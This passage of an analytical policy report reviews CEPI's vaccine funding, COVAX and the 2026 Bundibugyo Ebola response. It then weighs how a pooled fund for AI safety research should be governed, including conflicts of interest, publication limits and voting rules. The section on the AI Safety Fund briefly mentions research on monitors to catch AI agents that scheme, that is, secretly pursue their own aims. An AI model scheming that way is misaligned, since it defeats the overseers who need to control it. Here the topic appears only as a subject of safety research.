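| Clover | $328 million | 67% effective; authorised in China in December 2022; never supplied COVAX |
| SK bioscience | $210 million | Licensed in South Korea in June 2022, when most demand had gone |
| Inovio | $23 million | Never licensed in the United States or Europe |
| CureVac | $15 million | 48% effective; withdrawn in October 2021 |
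| Moderna | $1 million | About 94% effective; one of the most widely used vaccines in rich countries |

These sums add up to about $1.36 billion. Novavax, Clover and SK bioscience account for 69% of it. All three made vaccines that worked, but other companies had supplied most of the world's doses by the time theirs were ready. Moderna, which made one of the best vaccines, accounts for less than 0.1%.

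CEPI's choices were reasonable given what was known in the spring of 2020. Nobody knew which vaccine would work, and Novavax's protein vaccine looked like a sensible hedge against the failure of the newer technologies. CEPI also gave large sums to companies partly because no rich government was funding them. Moderna needed little from CEPI because the United States paid it up to $955 million for development alone.

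CEPI's $1 million may still have been a good investment, because it paid for Moderna's first doses. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in that year, or about 39,000 a day. If CEPI's money brought Moderna's vaccine forward by even one day, it could have saved many lives for little money. But the US government was already working with Moderna on the vaccine and might have paid for the doses within days, so CEPI may not have saved any time.

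The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine is a stronger case. Oxford's scientists would have developed it without CEPI, since the British government was paying for trials and the United States promised up to $1.2 billion in May 2020. But those governments wanted doses for their own people first. CEPI's $384 million mostly funded manufacturing, under a deal in which AstraZeneca promised 300 million doses for COVAX. CEPI therefore probably helped mainly by getting more doses to poorer countries sooner, which is worth a lot, though less than developing the vaccine itself.

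### COVAX

COVAX was a joint scheme for buying vaccines. CEPI was responsible for development and manufacturing, Gavi for buying, and WHO for advising on how to share out the doses. Its founders wanted rich and poor countries to buy together. A rich country would pay for its own doses and gain some insurance in case the vaccines it had ordered separately failed, while donors would pay for 92 poorer countries and territories. All participants would receive doses at roughly the same pace until each had enough for 20% of its people.

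COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. In September of that year it cut its forecast to 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it ended 2021 at less than half the original target.

Rich countries undermined the plan first. They joined COVAX but also signed their own contracts, and by the end of 2020 they had reserved most of the doses manufacturers expected to make in the following months. Gavi had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by then, but the money arrived in the winter, too late for Gavi to place large orders in the summer of 2020.

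COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute, for its early doses. In March 2021 India stopped exports to deal with a severe wave of COVID-19 at home, and shipments to COVAX resumed only in November. Novavax, which was supposed to be another large supplier, fell behind on manufacturing and regulatory approval. Gavi had paid it almost $700 million in advance and received few doses in return. The two settled in 2024, when Novavax agreed to repay up to $475 million in cash or credit for future vaccines.

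COVAX later recovered and had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories when it closed at the end of 2023, but many arrived after their recipients had already been infected. Some causes of the delay were outside any fund's control, since neither CEPI nor Gavi could make India export vaccines during an emergency. Raising the money before the pandemic and spreading production over more countries would have helped with the others.

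### The Bundibugyo epidemic

The 2026 epidemic is the best test so far of what CEPI has built since 2017 and of its 100-day aim. The virus belongs to a family that CEPI made a priority in 2023.

| 2026 | Days since first alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 0 | WHO hears of an unknown deadly illness in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| 15 May | 10 | A laboratory in Kinshasa identifies Bundibugyo virus |
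| 17 May | 12 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 1 June | 27 | CEPI announces up to $50 million for Moderna, $8.6 million for Oxford and the Serum Institute, and $3.2 million for IAVI |
| by 9 June | 35 | CEPI adds a fourth candidate, from Public Health Vaccines ($1.9 million) |
| about 23 July | 80 | The first volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine |
| early August | about 90 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
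| 27 August | 114 | CEPI adds a fifth candidate, from Minapharm (up to $16.5 million) |
| late October | about 172 | An efficacy trial called Tumaini begins with Ervebo, the vaccine against the Zaire species |
| 4 November | 183 | WHO's advisers recommend adding two vaccines made for Bundibugyo |
| 30 November | 209 | Oxford's vaccine enters the trial |

The first alert concerned a cluster of deaths that included four health workers within four days, according to WHO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026). The virus had probably been spreading for weeks or months by then. Wellcome's *The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* explains that rapid Ebola tests generally detect the Zaire species, so confirming Bundibugyo required a specialist laboratory. The timeline in the table therefore starts late, and faster vaccine development could not have made up for the delay.

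WHO counted 105 confirmed cases in the country on 24 May. There were more than 560 by the time CEPI added its fourth candidate, according to Pandemic PACT. The count passed 7,200 in mid-September, with over 3,500 deaths (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). It had passed 12,100 by 30 November, according to CEPI, and there is still no licensed vaccine.

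CEPI missed the 100-day target by a wide margin, but some steps were very fast. It announced its first three awards, totaling $61.8 million, 15 days after the emergency declaration. At that time, CEPI (2026) acknowledged, no Bundibugyo vaccine was in clinical development anywhere. CEPI committed this money without waiting for a donor, before the United States announced its $50 million for the response. Being able to do this is one of the clearest advantages of a pooled fund with unrestricted money in the bank.

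CEPI says the response reached some milestones faster than the Covid-19 response did. This is true of Oxford's vaccine, which reached its first volunteer about 80 days after the first report to WHO, compared with 114 days in 2020. Moderna was slower this time, taking about 90 days compared with 76 in 2020. Both were much faster than the vaccine makers of 2014, but that epidemic is a low standard, and some of the gain came from WHO declaring an emergency after 12 days instead of 138.

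Sharing samples and running tests caused more trouble than vaccine design. CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, trial sites and manufacturers within three days of the declaration. One of the laboratories, the Uganda Virus Research Institute, already had tests, reagents and samples from survivors. But moving samples across borders required agreements that nobody had negotiated in advance, and there was too little capacity for animal tests. Researchers also still lacked a quick way to measure an immune response.

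The most surprising delay was with Ervebo, which needed no development but still took almost six months to enter testing. It was already licensed against the Zaire species, and by late August the Democratic Republic of Congo had an allocation of 20,000 doses for a trial. Yet on 13 October the organisers were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The first participant received a dose in late October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026).

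There were good reasons for caution. WHO had called the evidence that Ervebo protects against other Ebola species "limited and inconclusive", and the trial was in a conflict zone. CEPI's *New studies to test whether existing Ebola vaccines can generate immune responses* (2026) describes $4.17 million of studies on the question, announced only in August. Still, a fund that wants a vaccine in 100 days has to be able to start a trial in far fewer than 172 days.

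CEPI's unrestricted money was enough to start five candidates but not to finish testing them. In August, Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI needed $128 million to keep the programme on track, and warned of delays to the late-stage trials. According to CEPI, South Korea, Italy and the Fund for Science and Technology have since joined the European Commission and the United States in supporting the programme.

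The other three candidates are well behind. WHO's advisers had picked IAVI's vaccine and Oxford's as the two priorities for early testing, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*. IAVI's vaccine uses the same technology as Ervebo, which can protect people quickly after one dose. But its makers first had to grow a stock of the starting virus, and at day 100 of the emergency CEPI was still arranging for another laboratory to take on production. Moderna's vaccine overtook IAVI's because Moderna could make doses much sooner.

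Oxford's vaccine reached the efficacy trial first, although CEPI initially promised Oxford about a sixth of what it promised Moderna. The comparison is a little unfair to Moderna, because its award included doses for later trials, while the Serum Institute could make Oxford's doses under an agreement CEPI already had. The institute has since produced about 620,000 doses, so if the vaccine works, health workers can start using it without waiting for manufacturing to begin.

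This is CEPI's strongest case for its money having made a difference. It funded both Bundibugyo vaccines that have reached human trials. Without CEPI, the American government might have paid Moderna directly, as it did in 2020, and it was already helping to fund Public Health Vaccines. But it seems unlikely that anyone else would have contracted three developers by 1 June. CEPI probably saved weeks, possibly months. Whether that saves lives depends on a trial that has only just begun testing the first of the two vaccines.

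### Whether CEPI should have been ready

Thomas Geisbert of the University of Texas Medical Branch helped develop a promising Bundibugyo vaccine more than 15 years ago, long before the epidemic, and a 2014 study found that it worked in monkeys, according to Houston Public Media's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won’t help this Ebola outbreak* reports that an early version protected every monkey but did not attract the investment needed for licensing, because most outbreaks involved other Ebola species. A 2023 study found high levels of protection when researchers vaccinated monkeys 20 to 30 minutes after infecting them.

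IAVI's candidate is based on material from the same university. In June 2026, CEPI promised $3.2 million for the virus stock needed to manufacture the candidate and for the first production tests. Somebody could have paid for this step at any time in the previous decade. Judging by Minapharm's award, taking a candidate from the laboratory through phase 1 costs up to $16.5 million, less than 0.4% of what contributors have given or pledged to CEPI since 2017.

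This looks like an obvious bargain only in hindsight, because Bundibugyo had caused just two recorded outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007 and in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2012. If CEPI had considered 50 viruses equally likely to cause the next epidemic, preparing one vaccine for each at Minapharm's price would have cost $825 million, more than CEPI raised at its launch. It would also have needed a second candidate for many of them in case the first failed.

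CEPI's own scientists had reportedly given priority to the Ebola family in 2017, so the case against its early choices rests on more than hindsight. Scientific American's *Ebola vaccines exist, but not for the strain in the current outbreak* quotes Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who has long wanted funders to plan for whole virus families and would ideally like one vaccine against all the Ebola and Marburg viruses. CEPI now shares this view. In January 2026, four months before the epidemic began, it and the European Union promised up to $26.7 million for such vaccines, according to CEPI's *Ambitious research to develop multivalent vaccines against multiple deadly filoviruses*.

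*The next Ebola outbreak is predictable*, by the consultancy Dalberg, argues that funders should compare viruses by how likely they are to spread to people, how much a late response would cost and how far along their vaccines are. In 2017, Bundibugyo would have scored well on vaccine progress, since a vaccine that worked in monkeys needed funding. It would have scored poorly on the number of past outbreaks.

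An earlier investment might have helped less than it seems. If a Bundibugyo vaccine had already passed phase 1 and doses had been in a freezer in May, but the efficacy trial had still started in late October, the vaccine would have entered the trial about five weeks earlier than Oxford's did. At the average rate since mid-September, there were about 2,200 confirmed cases in five weeks, and a trial would have vaccinated only some of the people at risk. The gain could have been much larger if the authorities had started a trial in June because a matched vaccine with human safety data was available, but that seems likely only if the trial team had also been ready.

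### What the independent reviewers found

CEPI commissioned its first independent review from MM Global Health Consulting in 2019. The firm read CEPI's documents and interviewed and surveyed people who dealt with the organisation. The pandemic broke out while the firm was reviewing the years up to December 2019, so after finishing that part in April 2020, it also reviewed CEPI's Covid-19 response up to August. CEPI published the two parts together.

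The people the firm consulted mostly thought well of CEPI, crediting it with filling an important gap, mobilising political support and reacting quickly to the pandemic. They were not very optimistic, however, that it would meet its targets for 2022. On CEPI's own scorecard, only seven of 15 indicators were on track in both 2018 and 2019, and the fundraising indicator needed "substantial action" each year.

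They also pointed out that CEPI had set outcome targets for 2022 but no yearly targets leading up to them. This made it hard to tell in 2019 whether a project was late. A research fund can promise to sign contracts, start trials and make decisions on time, even though it can't promise a successful vaccine by a given year.

Some of the concerns raised in 2020 can now be checked against what happened. Many people told the reviewers that manufacturing capacity was the critical gap in the Covid-19 response, and the following year COVAX ran out of doses. Some worried that CEPI worked too little with multinational companies, which could become a serious problem if a vaccine had to be made in large quantities. AstraZeneca, the one multinational with a large CEPI contract, later supplied far more doses than Novavax or Clover. Others feared that too many candidates used the virus's spike protein,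 but this turned out not to matter because the most successful vaccines all used it.

The reviewers found confusion about how far through development CEPI should take a vaccine. Most people agreed that some public body should support late trials and manufacturing, but they disagreed on whether it should be CEPI. Few realised that CEPI was already helping to pay for a phase 3 chikungunya trial. People were also unsure about the role of the Investors Council, how the Scientific Advisory Committee reached its decisions, and what the Joint Coordination Group, a body meant to bring CEPI's partners together, did.

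The review is good evidence of what CEPI's partners thought in 2020, but it cannot show whether the money was well spent. Many of those partners had given money to CEPI or received money from it, and the review ended three months before the first large Covid-19 trial reported results. According to the review, nobody could judge the real effect of CEPI's access terms until its vaccines were in use. The 2022 external review of the Covid-19 contracts addressed that question, but it did not try to estimate what would have happened without CEPI.

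CEPI's own assessment of the Bundibugyo response is the most detailed so far. CEPI was fairly frank about the gaps, but the assessment was also part of an appeal for money. CEPI itself has called for independent monitoring of progress towards the 100-day target. The monitors should probably start with the three months between the first volunteer in July and the start of the efficacy trial.

### Results at Gavi and the Global Fund

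Gavi and the Global Fund can show much larger results, and researchers have better ways to check them. Gavi supports countries below an income limit, so researchers can compare countries just under the limit with similar ones just above it that get no help. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2019) did this for the original limit of $1,000 a year per person in *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates*.

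The study found no increase in vaccination rates for cheap vaccines that countries were already using. Gavi's money had largely replaced what governments or other donors would have spent. For newer and more expensive vaccines, against rotavirus and a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, the estimated effects were large, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The results apply to countries near the income limit for Gavi support and may not hold for the poorest, which could not have paid for the vaccines without help. Still, they show that crediting a fund with every child vaccinated with its money can overstate its effect.

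The Global Fund ran a pilot scheme to subsidise the best malaria drugs, including those sold in private shops. Tougher and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of the Affordable Medicines Facility*, surveyed shops and clinics in seven African countries before and after the scheme began. In most of the pilots, the share of outlets that stocked the drugs rose by between 26 and 52 percentage points, and prices in private shops generally fell by more than a dollar per adult treatment. The study had no comparison group, so other factors may have contributed, but the changes were so large and quick that the subsidy very likely caused most of them. The survey did not measure whether fewer people died.

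Both studies examined products that already worked. If a subsidy gets an effective malaria drug into a village shop, it is reasonable to expect the drug to cure people. More money doesn't make a vaccine candidate effective, and CureVac's investors funded one that wasn't effective enough. The Global Fund's success is therefore evidence that a pooled fund can raise money, manage contracts and deliver goods on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether the fund's experts can pick good research.

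A research fund could still use the method of the Gavi study. When CEPI called for Covid-19 vaccines, 114 organisations applied. CEPI could track the applicants that narrowly missed out and compare them with those that narrowly succeeded. If the rejected projects did just as well with other funding, CEPI's grants probably added little. If most of them stopped, that would be much better evidence of CEPI's contribution than a count of the vaccines it has backed.

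## What would carry over to a pooled fund for AI safety science

Governments, foundations and AI companies already jointly fund some AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded just over £27 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, runs the AI Safety Fund, which has raised just over $10 million. These amounts total about $46 million, roughly what CEPI receives every five weeks.

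A larger fund would need firmer rules than these two have. Most of the differences between vaccines and AI safety research justify changing one of the health funds' rules rather than having contributors spend separately. The hardest case is research that tests the products of the companies paying for it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project funds research on alignment, which means building AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI had added £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft had also promised support, according to the British government's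 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers. They include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and several philanthropic funders and venture investors.

Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first submitted a short outline, which the institute's researchers reviewed. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then spent a few weeks improving the proposal with one of the institute's researchers, called a research sponsor. A panel without the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions, according to the institute's *The Alignment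 Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Excluding the sponsors was sensible because someone who has worked on a proposal for weeks will want it to win. Sixty projects, about 7% of those that applied, received grants averaging roughly £450,000.

Contributors do get a say, though mainly over their own money. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications "according to their own criteria". Researchers sign their grant agreement with the funder or funders paying them. Only some funders accept applications from companies, and a company may get venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) links the money to four Canadian projects.

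The Alignment Project is therefore only partly a pooled fund. Its contributors share an application form, a shortlist and expert reviewers, but at least some of them keep their money separate.

OpenAI came closest to pooling. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the project support more proposals that reviewers have already vetted. OpenAI joined when much of the expert review was over, so it had little left to influence, but the published rules would let it score applications in a later round.

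The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but its announcement of the grants does not name the people who selected the recipients. A fund can hardly avoid such connections in a field with so few leading researchers, but it can publish the names of its panel members and which proposals each member was recused from.

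### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum and set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed money.

The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, independently administered the AI Safety Fund when it made its first grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The four companies' association therefore manages money for research on the kind of product they make. Nobody seems to have planned this. A fund can prevent it by requiring an independent administrator in its constitution and naming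 a replacement in advance.

In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or explain what part the contributors played. Some of the grants cover subjects that could be awkward for the companies. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. But the list includes only successful proposals, so it doesn't show which ones the reviewers turned down.

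The Forum plans to spend the AI Safety Fund's remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. It has not announced a new fundraising round on the fund's page, so the fund looks more like a one-time collection than a fund with replenishments.

### Gavi as a model for access, CERN as a model for safety

Other joint AI funds have more money or larger targets, but their purpose is not safety research. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, governments, philanthropies and technology companies launched Current AI with $400 million to support public datasets and open-source tools. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants $3 billion for a global fund that would give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN Geneva (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would present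 his recommendations for it "soon".

The published proposals that borrow from Gavi and the Global Fund also concern access. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine international funds, including these two, to work out how poorer countries could pay for data, algorithms and computing power. It recommends that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that independent experts review proposals, that contributors replenish the fund every three to five years, and that the fund keep enough cash for 12 months of spending. It presents its findings as hypotheses because nobody has yet tested them on AI. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from ITS Rio in Brazil, uses Gavi as its only model. It suggests "compute bonds" like Gavi's vaccine bonds, but governments might still be repaying investors after the chips had gone out of date.

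None of these proposals uses CEPI as a model for safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests Gavi and the Global Fund as models for spreading access to AI, but for safety research it suggests CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Its proposed "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models. The paper warns that the project might not get good enough access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

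A fund like CEPI avoids much of the second difficulty, because a grant lets researchers stay where they are. It can also start sooner than a shared laboratory. Chatham House points out that building CERN's main accelerator took more than a decade and over 10,000 scientists and engineers, although an AI laboratory could add computers much faster. A shared laboratory makes more sense for experiments that need more computing power than any university can afford, but a fund could rent that power for its grantees, as the Alignment Project does by offering cloud computing.

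Joint government bodies for AI have had trouble with more basic tasks. The Global Partnership on AI, which brought governments together on AI policy, struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). In July 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced that it would merge the partnership with its own AI work.

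Any pooled fund also has to compete with very large single funders. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One per cent of that, $250 million, would be several times the combined money in the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. A pooled fund can hardly match that amount, so it has to offer something else, such as the assurance that no one company or founder decides which research gets money.

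### Research without a licence at the end

A vaccine developer knows it has succeeded when its vaccine passes its trials and a regulator licenses it. Alignment methods have no such regulator, and people who work on AI safety don't agree on what they are trying to produce. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), "AI safety" has at least four meanings in different communities. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* recounts Kaushik and Korda's argument against a Manhattan Project for alignment, which is that the original project had a single goal, whereas thousands of AI researchers have thousands of ideas about what safety means and how to achieve it.

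That is a better argument against one big laboratory than against a fund, which can back several ideas at once, as CEPI did with vaccine technologies. But it does create a risk that contributors will expect different things. A government may think it is paying for protection against biological weapons, and a foundation may think it is paying for AI systems that treat people fairly. CEPI's founders surveyed their partners to find out what they could agree on. The Alignment Project asks two fairly precise questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to build systems that don't try. A safety fund should likewise define its field before asking for money.

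A pooled fund could begin with an existing list of priorities, as CEPI began with WHO's list of diseases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a high level of agreement among experts from companies, countries and institutions, and its contributors hope that funders will use it. The list can keep a single donor from setting the agenda, though it won't determine how much money each subject should get.

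CEPI's way of scoring proposals would carry over less well. Its reviewers could estimate a vaccine candidate's chance of getting through phase 2 because phase 2 was well defined. Reviewers of an alignment proposal can judge whether the team is competent and likely to finish, but they have much less evidence about whether the result will make a future AI system safer. If a fund multiplied such guesses together, the score would look more precise than it was.

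Paying in stages would suit some projects. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are using an Alignment Project grant to test a method of training AI models with more predictable results. They can try it on a small model, then on a larger one, and the fund can stop paying if it fails. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have a grant to study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Their work may change direction halfway through for good reasons, so fixed milestones could do harm. The grants are also much smaller than CEPI's, so a thorough outside review at every stage could use up a noticeable part of the money.

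As with CEPI, rejected applicants could help show whether such a fund makes a difference. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, and the institute could ask those teams whether they found funding elsewhere.

Vaccines have a regulator and buyers such as Gavi, but nobody buys safety methods on behalf of the public, so AI companies have to adopt them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability. A research fund can't provide those, and more research money would not have prevented such incidents.

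The lack of an end product is a reason not to adopt CEPI's scoring formula and uniform milestones, but it doesn't weaken the case for pooling. If anything, contributors have more reason to share the risk when nobody knows which idea will work.

### Companies that pay for tests of their own products

CEPI gives money to companies, and its main worry is whether they will keep their promises about price and supply. An AI safety fund may receive money from companies and use it to find faults in those companies' products. A company could then prefer research that makes its competitors look worse, or ask the fund to delay a difficult test until after a product launch.

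*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends mostly philanthropic funding for a related task, international monitoring for signs that people are losing control of AI systems, so that the work is independent of the companies being monitored. But it also cautions that AI safety philanthropy comes mainly from the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, and that analysts tend to adopt their funders' priorities. It concludes that contributions from many governments would be more appropriate.

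A research fund could follow the less drastic example of Japan's GHIT, where companies contribute money but outside scientists choose the grants. This should work for general alignment research, which may benefit all the companies. OpenAI accepted the same arrangement when it promised not to influence the Alignment Project's choices. A published rule would be safer than a promise because it would also bind companies that contribute later.

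Companies could still apply pressure by stopping their payments or refusing to let researchers examine their models. The Alignment Project would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI stopped paying. Ho and colleagues named model access as a main difficulty for any international safety project, and Chatham House warns that such a body would depend on what the companies chose to tell it. CEPI can withhold the next payment from a vaccine company that doesn't cooperate, but a safety fund that pays a university would have no payment to withhold from an AI company.

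The fund could therefore ask for access at the beginning. A company that wanted to contribute would sign an agreement to pay and to give grantees a defined level of access for the same number of years. If it shut out a researcher whose findings it disliked, it would breach the agreement, just as if it had missed a payment. Companies may refuse such terms, but the fund would then at least know before it started which experiments it could not fund.

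Contributions of computing power raise a smaller problem. A company might give cloud credits with a list price of $10 million that cost it $4 million to provide. If the fund counts the list price, the company gets two and a half times as much influence per dollar as a government that pays cash. CEPI avoids this by giving votes only for money paid into its general fund, and a safety fund could copy that rule unchanged.

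*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* goes in the opposite direction and lets companies choose. In this 2024 proposal, the government insures AI developers against catastrophic risks, collects fees from them, and uses the revenue to top up safety projects that the developers themselves support. It would calculate the top-up by quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

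total for the project = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If four companies each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one company gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government pays nothing. The proposal acknowledges the risk of fraud, since one company posing as four could collect the extra $12 million. Even without fraud, the method would suit shared tools better than critical tests, because companies might gladly pay for a better way to monitor AI agents but have little reason to pay for a test that could delay their own products.

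The companies' conflict of interest is a reason to deny them a vote on grants for alignment methods, and it may be a reason to refuse their money altogether for tests of their own products. A fund could pay for those tests from a separate account that takes money only from governments and foundations. This would not remove company influence completely, because company money spent on other work would free other donors' money for tests, and a company that left would still shrink the fund's total. But researchers would not have to publish a result damaging to a company knowing that it had paid for their work.

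### Five-year money and shorter plans

CEPI's current strategy covers 2022 to 2026. A safety fund with the same calendar would have set its priorities before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It would have had to revise them at once, because the much more capable GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Viruses can surprise CEPI too, as Covid-19 did, but Lassa fever has changed little between 2022 and 2026.

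Slow grant-making makes this worse. The Frontier Model Forum called for proposals on subjects such as evaluating AI agents in late 2024 and announced the grants in December 2025. An applicant who had planned to test the best agents of 2024 would have had to start with different ones. The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025, planned to be much quicker and tell applicants the result by 19 November, but it did not announce its grantees until February 2026.

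Neither case shows that contributors should commit for shorter periods. Researchers need to know that they will have a salary next year, and most Alignment Project grants were meant to last between six and 24 months. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that the next round would open that summer. It now says on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Any team that spent the spring preparing an application has to look elsewhere. This would be less likely if the contributors had signed agreements for several rounds.

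A fund can keep the health funds' long agreements and shorten only its spending plan. Contributors could commit for five years while a scientific committee revised the priorities every six or 12 months. A fund with $200 million for five years would spend about $40 million a year, so the 12-month reserve that Velasco and colleagues recommend would also be about $40 million. Part of that reserve could pay for urgent work, because a new model with an unexpected ability might require a response as quick as CEPI's first Bundibugyo awards.

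### Results that not every contributor should see

A detailed study of how an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the AI Safety Fund has already helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether advanced models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology. Researchers can safely publish a model's score on such a test, but publishing every question and answer might not be safe.

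The Alignment Project sets limits on publication case by case, depending on the funding source and the kind of project. This is flexible, but researchers don't know when they apply what they will be allowed to publish. It could also let a project's funder influence what the public learns about it. A better rule would give the decision to a small committee that includes no contributors to the fund, and let it withhold dangerous details but not embarrassing conclusions.

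CEPI's practice of letting contributors read board papers and full contracts would cause more trouble. In a safety fund, a company with the same rights could read about weaknesses in a competitor's model before the competitor had fixed them. It could also obtain the questions of an unpublished test and train its own model on them, making the test much less informative. Under the Alignment Project's terms, researchers own what they produce, but the project receives a worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. That should help companies adopt a new safety method, but it would be the wrong licence for a test that has to stay secret.

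Governments could also misuse sensitive findings, and some of them are rivals. Chatham House notes that most leading AI laboratories are in the United States or China. A fund that included both governments could pay for theory, open tools and much of the research into how AI models work internally, which may not require the latest models. It would be much harder for the fund to pay for research on how to break into a model that either government uses.

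Most research can therefore be funded jointly, though its sensitivity is an argument against equal access to papers. A small part, such as detailed tests of weapons knowledge, may be too sensitive to fund jointly. A single government, or a few that already share secrets, can commission that work separately.

### An invented fund of $200 million

Suppose two governments, two foundations and three AI companies set up a safety fund.

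| Contributor | Kind | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Government | $70 million | 35% |
| B | Government | $30 million | 15% |
| C | Foundation | $40 million | 20% |
| D | Foundation | $10 million | 5% |
| E | Company | $25 million | 12.5% |
| F | Company | $15 million | 7.5% |
| G | Company | $10 million | 5% |

Each of the seven has one vote, so any four can pass a proposal. The three companies and foundation D can therefore decide how to spend the whole $200 million, although they contributed only $60 million of it.

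Under CEPI's double majority they can't, because supporters must also account for more than $100 million. A and C can block a proposal, since they hold $110 million. A can't block one alone, because the other six hold $130 million. A and B can also block one, because they hold exactly $100 million and the remaining $100 million is not more than half. Ties like this are quite likely in a small fund whose members give round sums, so the founders should decide beforehand how to treat them.

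The double majority has a more serious weakness here. The companies and D can block any proposal, even though they can't pass one, because A, B and C have only three votes between them. That matters a great deal when the proposal is to test the companies' products. The companies can also pass a proposal with only A's support, since the four would have four votes and $120 million. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could steer the fund by voting with the companies.

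If the Global Fund's seat formula were used to allocate four seats, treating companies and foundations like governments and counting only current contributions, the first threshold would be a quarter of the money. A passes it with 35%, and the companies reach it exactly if they join together. That leaves two seats and 40% of the money, so the next threshold is 20%. C reaches it exactly, and B and D, with 20% between them, can share the last seat. If the companies did not join together, E could take the last seat alone, unless a group with a larger share formed. Joining guarantees the companies a seat and gives F and G a part in it.

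Each of the four seats has one vote, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The companies can't pass or block anything by themselves, but any two seats can block a proposal. With four seats, A would have 25% of the votes, which would break Velasco and colleagues' rule that no contributor should have more than 20%. The fund would need at least five seats to meet that rule.

The last arrangement adds five independent members to these four, for a board of nine in which five votes pass a proposal. The table compares the four arrangements, assuming that everyone attends and that D shares B's seat on the two boards.

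| | One vote each | Double majority | Four seats | Nine members, five independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the companies and D pass a proposal? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can the companies and D block one? | Yes | Yes | Only if B agrees | No |
| Can A and the companies pass one? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can A block one alone? | No | No | No | No |
| Can A and C block one? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

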